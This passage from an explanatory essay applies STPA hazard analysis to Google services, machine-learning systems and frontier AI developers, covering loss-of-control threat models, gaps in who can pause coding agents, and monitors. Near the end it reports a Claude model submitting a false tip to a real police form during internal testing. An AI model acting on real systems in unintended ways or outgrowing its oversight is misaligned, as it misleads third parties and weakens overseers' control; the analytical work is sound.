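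A failed project elsewhere shows what can happen without training. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to an important information system. They scored it from 0 to 3 on 70 items based on the SAE standard for STPA. Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3, while two did not apply. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing the expected results. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing the work.

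Young, like Thomas, has a stake in STPA because Young created a version of it for security, and their recommendations include courses and facilitators. SAE also published the standard only in March 2025, presumably after some of the work had been done, so the team could not have followed it. Even so, it is hard to blame the method when the scores are that low. The standard could also make STPA easier to test. If the method's supporters accept it as the measure of a proper analysis, then a serious flaw missed by a team that met the standard would be evidence against the method. A low score doesn't prove that the work was useless, since Google's partial analyses might score badly on the same worksheet despite finding real flaws.

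### The misnamed cities

Google has also used CAST, the companion method for investigating accidents, on a fault in its maps. Barroso (2025), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, describes what happened after Google imported city names from a US Census dataset. The names were correct in 44 states and wrong for some cities in the other six. Users on Reddit asked why "balance" had appeared next to certain city names. (The Census Bureau uses the word for what remains of a city merged with its county, once the separate towns inside it are left out.)

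Google had checked the dataset before publishing it and found nothing wrong. After users complained, an automated process began to restore the old data while staff corrected names by hand, and the two sets of repairs conflicted.

Google's ordinary review named two root causes: the evaluation tools were inadequate, and the sample of states that staff had checked was a poor one. Its improvement plan dealt with tools and evaluation. Barroso then applied CAST and asked why each controller's decisions had made sense at the time:

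| Controller | What it did | What it believed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme managers | Set weak rules for imports | The data were produced in the same way for every state | They had never imported city names from the Census before |
| Programme managers | Imported the faulty data | The evaluation had found no problem | They did not know that the default checks did not suit this kind of data |
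| Evaluation | Passed on the wrong names | The updates were fine | Nothing checked for misnamed cities |
| Engineers | Delayed the repair | Restoring the data might be slow, and programme managers would fix names quickly by hand | Teams had changed and responsibilities had become unclear |

The programme managers relied on a reasonable assumption about the states, as the Snapshot Differ did about the map, and nothing in the system tested either assumption.

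Barroso also found that the datasets and the environment had changed over the years while the controls on evaluation, tools and incident response had weakened, which no single decision explains. The CAST plan therefore covered incident response as well as tools and evaluation. This is an improvement, because the conflict between repairs would otherwise remain. But the ordinary review had already listed the conflicting fixes among the things that went wrong and left them out of its plan, so a more careful ordinary review might have been enough. Barroso also had that review's results before starting. The claim that CAST's lessons and recommendations are far better is one Google STPA instructor's judgement about one incident.

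### Designing for safety and adapting to surprises

The misnamed cities suggest that making a system safe once, at the design stage, may not be enough. The controls had weakened as the system changed, and people improvised repairs that helped in some ways but also interfered with each other. *Resilience engineering*, a school of safety research, studies how people keep complex systems working in conditions nobody planned for. Its supporters have long disagreed with Leveson.

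The blog post *safe by design* (2020), written during MIT's STAMP workshop, describes two views of how systems are kept safe. Leveson holds that the design should make a system safe, so an accident means the designers left a hazard uncontrolled. Resilience engineers answer that every design has gaps, which operators fill by adapting their work. These adaptations usually make the system safer, but investigators tend to notice only the ones that precede an accident. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues call the two approaches "centralized control" and "guided adaptability".

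*Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), from the same blog, applies the objection to online services. Its author doubts that a process model and a decision rule can capture how people use workarounds or respond to pressure to deliver. A workaround may create a control loop that is missing from the diagram. The software also changes every day, so no group of engineers ever knows enough to draw all of its loops. Each recommendation from an analysis changes the system again and may add a new hazard. When the author asked, Leveson and Thomas knew of no accidents in systems designed with STPA. The author found this worrying, because it meant that no accident had yet exposed a weakness in the method. The author still considered STPA worth using on software, and cited Akamai, which delivers web content, as proof that it could be done.

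The road-closure redesign could produce a new hazard of this kind. Suppose the supplier's list omits a parade, and someone at Google closes the road by hand. The original Snapshot Differ never checks the map, so it would leave that closure alone, but the redesigned one might remove it because it isn't on the list, undoing the repair every time a new list arrives. Designers can prevent this by having the program ignore closures from other sources. An analyst could also find the hazard by asking when the command to remove a closure would be unsafe. But someone has to analyse the new design as well as the old one, and has to know that colleagues sometimes close roads by hand.

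Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, accepts more of the objection than her critics' summaries suggest. She writes that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and that designers must let them be flexible and handle unexpected events. The design should also keep the system safe when people's behaviour varies. She disagrees with Erik Hollnagel, who named the two approaches Safety-I and Safety-II and urges organisations to concentrate on what goes right. She considers "what goes right" too vague to guide anyone, since a chemical plant can meet its daily production target and release toxic chemicals on the same day. Long success also makes people overconfident, so she wants engineers to look for hazards before they cause accidents and to learn from the accidents that still happen.

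This answers the charge that STPA treats people merely as sources of error, but it doesn't settle how much designers can foresee. *safe by design* also quotes Leveson's claim, from an unpublished paper, that it is "usually possible to predict the emergent behavior" of engineered systems. That is easier to believe of an aircraft's brakes, which may stay the same for decades, than of a service that gets a new version every week.

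The blog's author concludes that depending on people to adapt is both dangerous and inevitable. Google works roughly on that basis, analysing designs in advance but keeping engineers on call for whatever the analysis missed. Those engineers can adapt only if the design gives them information, time and the authority to act. In the quota outage, they had time but lacked the information.

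## STPA applied to machine-learning systems, from 2022

The programs in Google's analyses followed rules that engineers had written, so anyone who wanted to know why the quota rightsizer cut a service's quota could read its code. Developers of a machine-learning system write the training procedure, but the system's behaviour depends largely on the training data. By 2022 researchers were asking what this means for hazard analysis. Some of them worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper *Exploring Opps in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) observes that regulations generally drive industry's hazard analysis methods more than safety science does, and asks what happens when a product has no regulations yet.

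### What a learned controller changes

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) contrasts AI with traditional software. Programmers give traditional software explicit rules and structured inputs, while an AI system takes in raw data such as images and stores what it has learned as a statistical model. This affects each step of STPA differently.

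A learned controller has no written decision rule, which mainly makes step 4 harder. Analysts can still write "the controller decides wrongly although its feedback is correct", but they have to run tests to find out when this happens, as with perception in self-driving cars. Step 3 is less affected, because whether a command is unsafe depends on the context and not on how the controller chose it.

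In step 2, analysts record how each controller represents the state of the system it controls. The specification for the A320's braking software defined how it distinguished "in the air" from "on the ground". A neural network that lands a drone may contain nothing that corresponds to this distinction. Analysts can list the information the network needs, but they can't look up whether the network represents it.

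Free text makes step 3 harder because a language model can write almost anything, whereas an engineer either rolls back a service or doesn't. Analysts have to group the model's outputs into a few actions, such as "give advice" and "refer the user to a person". Most errors then fall under one type, a command that the controller gives when it should not. The four types therefore offer less guidance, and the analysis depends more on which contexts the analysts think of.

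Finally, retraining can change the controller's behaviour, and new users can find unplanned uses. Either can make any step of the analysis out of date, including the list of losses in step 1. A company that buys its model from a supplier may also receive a new version without asking for it.

### Three systems and how people built them

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three kinds of machine learning in *From Silos to Systems*, first published in October 2024 and since revised. Rismani carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and Dobbe and Moon reviewed them.

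| System | Type of model | Role of people in use | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies | Linear regression | A doctor decides what to do about an alert | A published paper and conversations with two of the developers |
| Insulin doses for an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning | None for each dose | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
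| Images for video storyboards | Text-to-image models | An artist uses the model as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

Step 1 of their adapted method, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), prompts analysts to consider social harms and poor performance as well as injury. The losses for the sepsis system include patients' privacy and doctors' reputations, and those for the storyboards include creativity and diversity. Leveson and Thomas already let stakeholders choose any loss, so the prompt is more of a reminder than a change to the method.

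Rismani and colleagues' bigger change was to draw the system boundaries around activities instead of the model, because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. They divided each project into three parts, such as collecting data, developing the model and using it, and drew a control structure for each part, making nine diagrams in total.

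Step 2 also allows a component's role to change. For example, the sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but the alert system in effect controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. Rismani and colleagues found that step 3 needed little modification.

In step 4 they added scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. They go too far in describing these scenarios as unique to AI. The fault behind Google's misnamed cities had a similar history, and the account of that fault does not depend on a learned model.

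### Hazards that begin in the data

The sepsis analysis shows why it helps to include the development process. It identified five hazards, nine unsafe control actions and four broad loss scenarios for data collection, and another five hazards and 12 unsafe control actions for model development.

One data hazard is that the training data contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model is supposed to give a warning before that point. If its training data include, for example, a test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, it may learn to detect their suspicion. It would look accurate on test data from the same records, because they contain the same clue, but it would perform worse in the hours before anyone suspects sepsis, when the hospital needs it most.

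The storyboard analysis identified missing feedback within the organisation. A responsible-AI analyst, whose job is to limit a product's harms, sent safety requirements for the data to product managers, who passed them on to data scientists. The data scientists sent the analyst no feedback, so the analyst could not tell whether the data met the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a step for approving data quality. In another scenario, the analyst has too little time to review the data before launch, and the product ends up with a poorly designed safety filter.

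Investigators can also use the diagrams to trace backward from an error to its causes. If an alert contributes to a wrong diagnosis, they can check whether the problem began with missing data, a badly trained model, a doctor who misunderstood the alert, or two of these together.

Some of the hazards do not fit a strict reading of the STPA handbook. One is that the system "does not evaluate adequately" for privacy and fairness, which looks like a cause of harm rather than a system state. Rismani and colleagues could reply that the system here is the development process, and poor evaluation is one of its states. But as the analysts draw more system boundaries, some hazards get further from anything that happens to a patient. Other results are ordinary component failures that an FMEA would also list, such as an insulin pump that does not release the required dose.

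The authors acknowledge that PHASE's results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and that control loops describe collaboration between people poorly. They recommend that several different analysts compare their lists. They have taught PHASE in a graduate ethics course, presented it at workshops, and revised it in response to comments. Other researchers have mostly adapted STPA in their own ways. For example, the paper on the reinforcement-learning method described next does not cite PHASE.

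### A simulated drone in the wind

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted STPA to controllers trained in this way. (A method with the reverse name, STPA-RL, uses reinforcement learning to help find loss scenarios.) RL-STPA has these steps:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints as in ordinary STPA.
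2. Divide the mission into phases, instead of drawing the usual control structure.
3. Train the controller on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately.
4. List the unsafe control actions for each phase.
5. Look for loss scenarios by experiment, adding disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays to see which conditions go with failure.
6. Either restrict where the controller may operate, or change its training and repeat the process from step 2.

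The test system was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They published results only for obstacle avoidance.

The analysts scored this phase separately, using a penalty of −5 × (*t* − *d*) / *t*, where *t* is the minimum separation and *d* is the measured distance to the obstacle. With *t* at 0.25 metres, a drone that passes 0.10 metres from a tree scores −3. The separate score lets the analysts judge one part of the controller's behaviour even though the training reward combined many goals.

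| Wind speed | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90% even without wind. The team attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s.

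Their own results don't support that conclusion. In still air, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the single tree, which violates the first safety constraint and is the first hazard on their list, even if the drone hits nothing. The sample was also small. The team reports 20 flights for the cases it describes in detail. If it flew 20 at each wind speed, the 95% success rate at 4.5 m/s means one failure, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

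The team responded by adding wind to the training in stages of 3 million time steps and penalising the drone for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of the retraining for a later paper, so it isn't known whether the changes worked.

RL-STPA also loses part of STPA's purpose, because it replaces the control structure with phases of the mission and so leaves out the people who launch the drone, check the weather or decide to cancel a flight. A wind limit of 4.5 m/s protects people only if someone measures the wind and has the authority to stop the flight. An analyst could bring these people back into the analysis by drawing an ordinary control structure around the drone and using RL-STPA only for the learned part.

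### Software that contains a language model

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), from the Software Engineering Institute, examines a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. One model converts each question into numbers, a retrieval program uses them to find relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. The loss to prevent is a planning decision based on false information.

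Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions and compared them with the existing ways of measuring language models. Some types of measurement were unrelated to the losses, and the research literature contained no way to measure risks to cybersecurity and information security. A developer who faces dozens of benchmarks can use STPA in this way to see which ones matter and where new tests are needed.

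The list itself is less distinctive, because ten of its 17 entries describe a component whose output is wrong, late or missing, which an FMEA would also cover. The more interesting entries concern the people around the model, such as "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs". A benchmark of the model can't detect that failure, because the problem lies in what the planning staff do with the model's answer.

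Walsh and colleagues later tested how much the security version of STPA misses. They imagined one person supervising a group of surveillance drones that use AI models. A defending team used the method to anticipate attacks and choose protections. An attacking team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of the method to plan attacks.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 were at least partly successful. The defenders had also left out the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable, which the attackers identified.

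Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop protections. It did so for about half the attacks, which may be a good result, but no other team tried to anticipate them with a different method. The exercise relied partly on judgement, since the teams decided that at least one attack needed practical testing to show whether it would work. The exercise is especially valuable because it counted the attacks the defenders missed, which most studies of STPA don't do. The true share of misses may be higher, because the attackers also thought in terms of STPA and could have overlooked some of the same attacks as the defenders.

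*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, two documents whose records name different model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These hazards came from applying the usual four types of unsafe control action to a new kind of system, although the paper presents them as ones that classical STPA never raises. Most are familiar problems of record-keeping and approval that an engineer could fix without understanding how the model works.

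### Towards industrial use

The published work closest to an industrial case is *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government. Charnetzki and Pomales were helping the Defense Department plan tests for language models that look up documents before they answer. They built on Schulker's work. Their example, an analyst who studies business competitors, is fictional.

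They found that listing hazards from a blank page was very difficult and slow even for experts. They therefore used STPA once to produce six general scenarios that other teams can adapt, and matched each scenario to types of test:

| Scenario | Tests of the model alone? | Tests of the whole system with its users? |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses the system for an unauthorised purpose | No | Yes |
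| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Yes | No |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | Yes | Yes |
| The user cannot correct a poor answer | No | Yes |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | No | Yes |

The paper lists no test of the model alone for three of the six scenarios, and it gives user testing as the only method for the last two. It rates the scenario in which a poor answer goes unnoticed as the most serious overall, with high technical risk and high impact.

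A ready-made list saves time, but a team that starts from six scenarios may stop looking for a seventh.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a system to warn operators about hydrogen leaks while a ship refuels. The system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can reduce the flow or start the ventilation. A separate shutdown system without AI acts automatically when sensors detect enough hydrogen to burn. The paper cites STPA but applies only part of it, drawing a control structure without listing any unsafe control actions.

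They argue that the forecasts add no risk to safety because the shutdown system is independent. An analyst who continued to step 3 would probably have written "the operator does not start the ventilation when hydrogen is building up", and in step 4 would have asked whether a reassuring forecast could be the reason. This is plausible because hydrogen can burn at a concentration of 4%, and when the system had to estimate the leak's size, its forecasts were wrong by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. That average includes readings far above 4%, so the error near the limit may be smaller. The display also shows how uncertain each forecast is, which helps if operators understand it. But if a forecast falsely reassured the operator, the automatic shutdown would be the only protection left, and the forecasts are meant to avoid relying on it.

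### An illustration: replies from a clinic

The question of what people do with a model's output also arises in many ordinary uses of AI. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a nurse checks each draft before it goes out. The clinic and all the figures here are invented.

**Step 1.** The losses are harm to a patient (L-1), loss of privacy (L-2) and loss of patients' trust (L-3). There are three hazards:

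- **H-1:** A patient has wrong or incomplete medical advice from the clinic (L-1, L-3).
- **H-2:** A patient with an urgent problem is waiting for a reply (L-1, L-3).
- **H-3:** Someone else has a patient's medical information (L-2, L-3).

**Step 2.** The nurse controls the replies and can approve, edit or discard a draft, or refer the patient to a doctor. The nurse's feedback is the patient's message, the medical record and the draft. The clinic's manager controls the nurse's workload and sees how many messages the nurse handles and how many drafts the nurse edits. The supplier controls the model and can replace it with a new version.

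**Step 3.** Approving a draft has no duration, so the last row uses one of the manager's control actions instead.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse does not refer the patient to a doctor when the message describes an urgent symptom | H-2 |
| Given | The nurse approves a draft when it recommends the wrong dose | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The nurse approves a draft after the patient has sent new information that changes the advice | H-1 |
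| Wrong duration | The manager stops extra checks too soon after the supplier changes the model | H-1 |

**Step 4.** The nurse might approve the wrong dose because of flawed feedback, such as a screen that doesn't show a recent blood test that makes the usual dose dangerous. The nurse might also have all the information but make a flawed decision, having started to skim the drafts after hundreds of them were correct. In the other two classes of scenario, the nurse corrects the dose, but either the software sends the original draft or the patient has already acted on an earlier message when the correction arrives.

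The skimming becomes more likely as the model improves. Suppose that at first 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the nurse catches 90% of them, so 5 reach patients. A new version makes only 10 such errors per 1,000 drafts, but the nurse now sees mistakes so rarely that the share caught falls to 40%. Six errors then reach patients, one more than before. The nurse would have to catch at least half of the new version's errors to keep patients as safe as they were.

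The manager's feedback, a count of edits, can make this worse because fewer edits could mean either better drafts or less careful checking. A manager who believes the drafts have improved may give the nurse more messages to handle, which leaves less time for each one.

An analyst could turn this scenario into a constraint that the clinic must know what share of serious errors the nurse catches and must act if it falls below a set level. The clinic could measure this share by occasionally inserting a draft with a deliberate error. This creates a new hazard, because a nurse who misses the error would approve the draft. The software must therefore block these drafts from reaching patients. The clinic could also have a second nurse reread a random sample of approved replies. For questions about doses, the nurse could decide on the answer before seeing the draft.

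### Findings beyond a test of the model

Rismani and colleagues make a similar argument about the sepsis alert. An audit could find the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable, but a baby could still be harmed because a doctor trusts a wrong alert or misreads a correct one. The argument is sound on this point, because a test of the model alone cannot show how its users will behave. The same is true of the missing feedback to the responsible-AI analyst and of Schulker's entry on human oversight.

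By contrast, an engineer could have run the drone test without STPA, because flying a simulated drone in stronger and stronger wind is an ordinary way to test a model. The analysis may have helped by leading the team to measure the drone's distance from the trees as well as whether it arrived. But Senczyszyn and colleagues claim only that their method could reveal what standard evaluation might miss, and they did not compare the two.

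It is also unclear how far STPA revealed new hazards rather than organising what people already knew. The sepsis model's developers set out to predict the illness before doctors suspected it, so they had reason to know about the clues a doctor's suspicion leaves. Rismani learned about the project from them and their paper. People have known for decades that they monitor reliable machines poorly. A nurse might have named the clinic's main hazard without drawing a diagram, but the diagram also connects that hazard to the manager's count of edits and the supplier's updates.

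None of these studies reports a predicted hazard that later occurred in use, and most could not have done so. The insulin controller was still in development, the drone flew only in simulation, and Charnetzki and Pomales invented their example. Flehmig and colleagues tested their forecasts on data from a simple channel instead of a ship. Text-to-image models were already in public use, but the analysts checked the hazards they identified against published research, so they were not making blind predictions. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar (2025) used STPA to identify risks when engineers rely on language models for safety work, and proposed training and validation to reduce them. Zafar adds that further research is needed to establish whether these measures work in practice.

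The sepsis system is the best candidate for a real test. At the time of the analysis, it was running in the background at a Dutch hospital, and doctors did not use its predictions. This setup lets researchers measure the model's accuracy, but not whether doctors trust it too much. If the hospital begins to show doctors the alerts, researchers could compare how often doctors order blood tests with and without an alert, and measure how often doctors miss sepsis when the system gives no alert.

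## STPA applied to the companies that build frontier AI, from 2025

Researchers who studied the sepsis alert traced its hazards from the hospital back to the people who collected the data and trained the model. Since 2025, other researchers have gone further and applied STPA to *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They treat the whole company as the system, including its staff, internal rules, monitoring software and AI agents.

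In a frontier AI company's control structure, a model is both a controlled process and a controller. It is controlled because engineers give it instructions and can shut it down, and it is a controller because the company uses it as a coding agent to write and run code on the company's systems. Feedback passes upwards from the agent to the engineers, safety staff and executives, and from the company to its regulators. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to produce quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. They must also report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

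### How developers look for hazards

Mylius found in 2025 that the developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published a more detailed account of its reasoning about one hazard. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) starts from a *threat model*, a description of how serious harm could come about. In this threat model, an AI model uses its powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic then divides the threat into specific pathways.

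In this structured approach, Anthropic's staff start with a model that misbehaves and work out what it could do. Analysts using STPA instead start with the losses and ask how each controller, including engineers and executives, could contribute to them. Anthropic's approach may well give a more detailed account of the danger it covers, but STPA is more likely to reveal harm in which the model does roughly what its instructions allow.

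Anthropic also looks for problems in records of what its models did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that the company ran over transcripts of recent internal tests. The monitors found several test environments that staff had set up wrongly, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. Such a search can reveal near misses, but only after they have happened.

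Google develops frontier models and uses STPA, but its published examples, such as the quota rightsizer and the road-closure software, concern its services rather than the supervision of its AI models.

### A list of ways to lose control

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a sudden takeover by a very capable system, a slow growth in society's dependence on AI, or a failure to control the products people use today. The phrase is broader still in STAMP, which treats every accident as a result of inadequate control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) propose the control loop as a common language, so that people with different fears can at least say which part of the loop they expect to fail.

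They took a simple loop, in which a person supervises a process that contains an AI model, and listed properties of AI that could cause trouble in each part of it. The supervisor's decision rule might be inadequate because the model processes information much faster than a person can, or because the organisation depends on the model too heavily. The rule might also lack a safety constraint that regulators should have supplied, because AI developed faster than they could agree on one.

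Analysts can read the table in either direction. An engineer responsible for a system can start from a hazard and look up possible causes, as prompts for STPA's fourth step. A policymaker can start from a property of AI, such as its speed, and look up what it might lead to. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

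The prompts could help analysts think of causes they would otherwise miss. But Barrett and colleagues did not compare the table with any other method, and they do not claim that it is complete. They limited it to systems already in operation, and left out groups of interacting agents and the managers and regulators above the supervisor. An analyst studying a developer could therefore use the table for ideas, but would still have to do the analysis.

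### Duties with no named holder

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did one in June 2026. They studied a developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own code. In their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. (Fillingham was also one of Barrett's co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

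Developers do not publish their control structures, so Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed one for a generic company. They drew on SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and the safety frameworks and model reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The generic company has reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and channels for reporting concerns. Its 15 controllers are six human roles, four pieces of infrastructure, and five AI models that monitor agents or review their code.

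The researchers checked this structure with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method for finding gaps in early descriptions of a system, which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. The study's findings about governance came from STECA, not STPA. The researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies across 21 control relationships. The public documents cover monitoring and code review in most detail, and the open questions there were mainly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The documents give much less detail on who sets the rules and makes the decisions.

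| Duty or power | Named holder | Feedback to the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to scale up models and how widely to deploy them | Executive safety officer | None specified |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None specified |
| Pause or restrict a model already in use, or fall back on a weaker one | None | None specified |
| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | None | None specified |
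| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries | None | None specified |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |

SB 53 requires the last two duties, so outsiders could reasonably expect to find out who performs them. Similarly, the public documents describe the company's automatic restrictions, such as software that limits which commands an agent may run, but not who writes them. If nobody has that job, many small exceptions can add up to a much weaker policy, because code reviewers judge one change at a time.

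The third row of Carlucci and colleagues' table shows that the company has some ability to pause or restrict a model already in use, but the documents do not specify who may order it. If a problem appeared after deployment, this is the power a company would need most urgently. Carlucci and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they emphasise that a named officer can widen a deployment while nobody named can narrow it. In their own table, the same officer can restrict deployment when deciding how to scale up.

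These are gaps in public documents, as the researchers stress, and a real company may have filled them all internally. The study also combines several companies into one generic developer, so a duty has a holder even if only one company names one. The public documents of a real company could therefore have more gaps than the study found.

Carlucci and colleagues describe their results as "one defensible application" of each method. Other analysts could have drawn a different structure from the same documents and found different hazards. Carlucci's team also worked at a high level of abstraction, did not rank the hazards, and had no operational data to confirm that any of them occurs.

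### From a loss to a constraint

For the STPA part of the study, the researchers used a much smaller control structure. It has three controllers, namely the safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. From six losses and eight hazards they arrived at seven control actions and 22 unsafe control actions. They followed one hazard, H-4, all the way through:

| Stage | Result |
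|---|---|
| Losses | The company loses proprietary information (L-1), or people lose control of its infrastructure or code (L-6) |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy (H-4) |
| Constraint to prevent the hazard | Safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover |
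| Constraint after a loss | The company must halt the model, audit its actions, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before resuming |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Loss scenarios | The team sees the need to act but internal procedures delay it, or the warning reaches the team late |

The constraints are the most useful part. A company could turn the first constraint into a rule that a new model does not receive the previous model's permissions until staff have tested the monitoring on it. The second also covers the case where that rule fails.

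The last two rows fit H-4 less well. A late shutdown is mainly a problem of speed, and the researchers list a separate hazard for agents that act faster than people can detect and intervene, but their table does not link late shutdown to that hazard. None of the seven control actions is an executive's decision to limit a model, although the second constraint calls for one. The nearest is an engineer changing one agent's permissions.

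Adding the executives to the diagram would fix this. The analyst could then write "the safety officer does not restrict the model when it has outgrown its safeguards", and one possible cause would be that nobody knows whose decision it is. The analysis would then show how the missing name in the public documents could contribute to a loss.

A mismatch can also grow without anyone making an obvious mistake. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine. Erik Hollnagel, Leveson's opponent in the dispute over Safety-II, developed the method. In one pattern from the study, staff grant exceptions to meet deadlines, trust grows as nothing goes wrong, and the volume of AI-written code rises while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they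 weaken oversight. Both schools can use the finding, since FRAM describes how the drift happens and STPA provides a constraint that the drift would violate.

### Language models as analysts

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate possible loss scenarios in all four classes for each unsafe control action, and they checked the results, about 250 in total. These scenarios were too detailed for such a simple control structure, so a second instance of the model grouped them into general types. The researchers report about 30 types, but their table lists 35.

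Using a language model here makes sense, because the number of questions grows fastest in the fourth step. But nobody wrote scenarios for the same control actions without the model, so we can't tell from the study whether the model found more than people would have, or what it missed. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider and do not guarantee full coverage.

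One of the study's eight hazards is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria or tools used to evaluate it. A developer that asked its own model to list the hazards of supervising that model would come close to this hazard. Having people write the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions first would reduce the risk, and so would using another company's model.

### An illustration: the false police tip

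Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. One case illustrates feedback at the scale of a company. The analysis below is only an illustration, and neither Anthropic nor the police carried it out.

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip through its form. The tip claimed that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect. After reading the transcript, Anthropic thought the model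 seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

The model had not broken its instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

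The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), citing the police statement, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the delay was 81 days, 72 to detect the tip and nine to report it.

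In STPA's terms, one loss would be police time wasted on a false lead in a murder case. The hazard is that a police system contains false information from the company's model and the police don't know its source. The controllers are the staff who run the test, and at least three of their actions could be unsafe:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Staff start the test when the model can submit invented information to real organisations | They assume that the list of forbidden actions covers everything harmful |
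| Not given | Staff do not stop the test after the model has submitted a false tip | They do not know about the tip |
| Mistimed | Staff warn the police weeks after the tip arrives | They learn of it late |

The second and third rows are feedback problems. Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did, but for ten weeks the information did not reach anyone who acted on it. Google's engineers likewise had no warning before the quota outage.

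The police could have been a second source of feedback, but they didn't know about the tip either. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it also kept officers from seeing the tip and complaining about it. Even an officer who had seen it would have struggled to trace it, because the model had left the contact fields blank.

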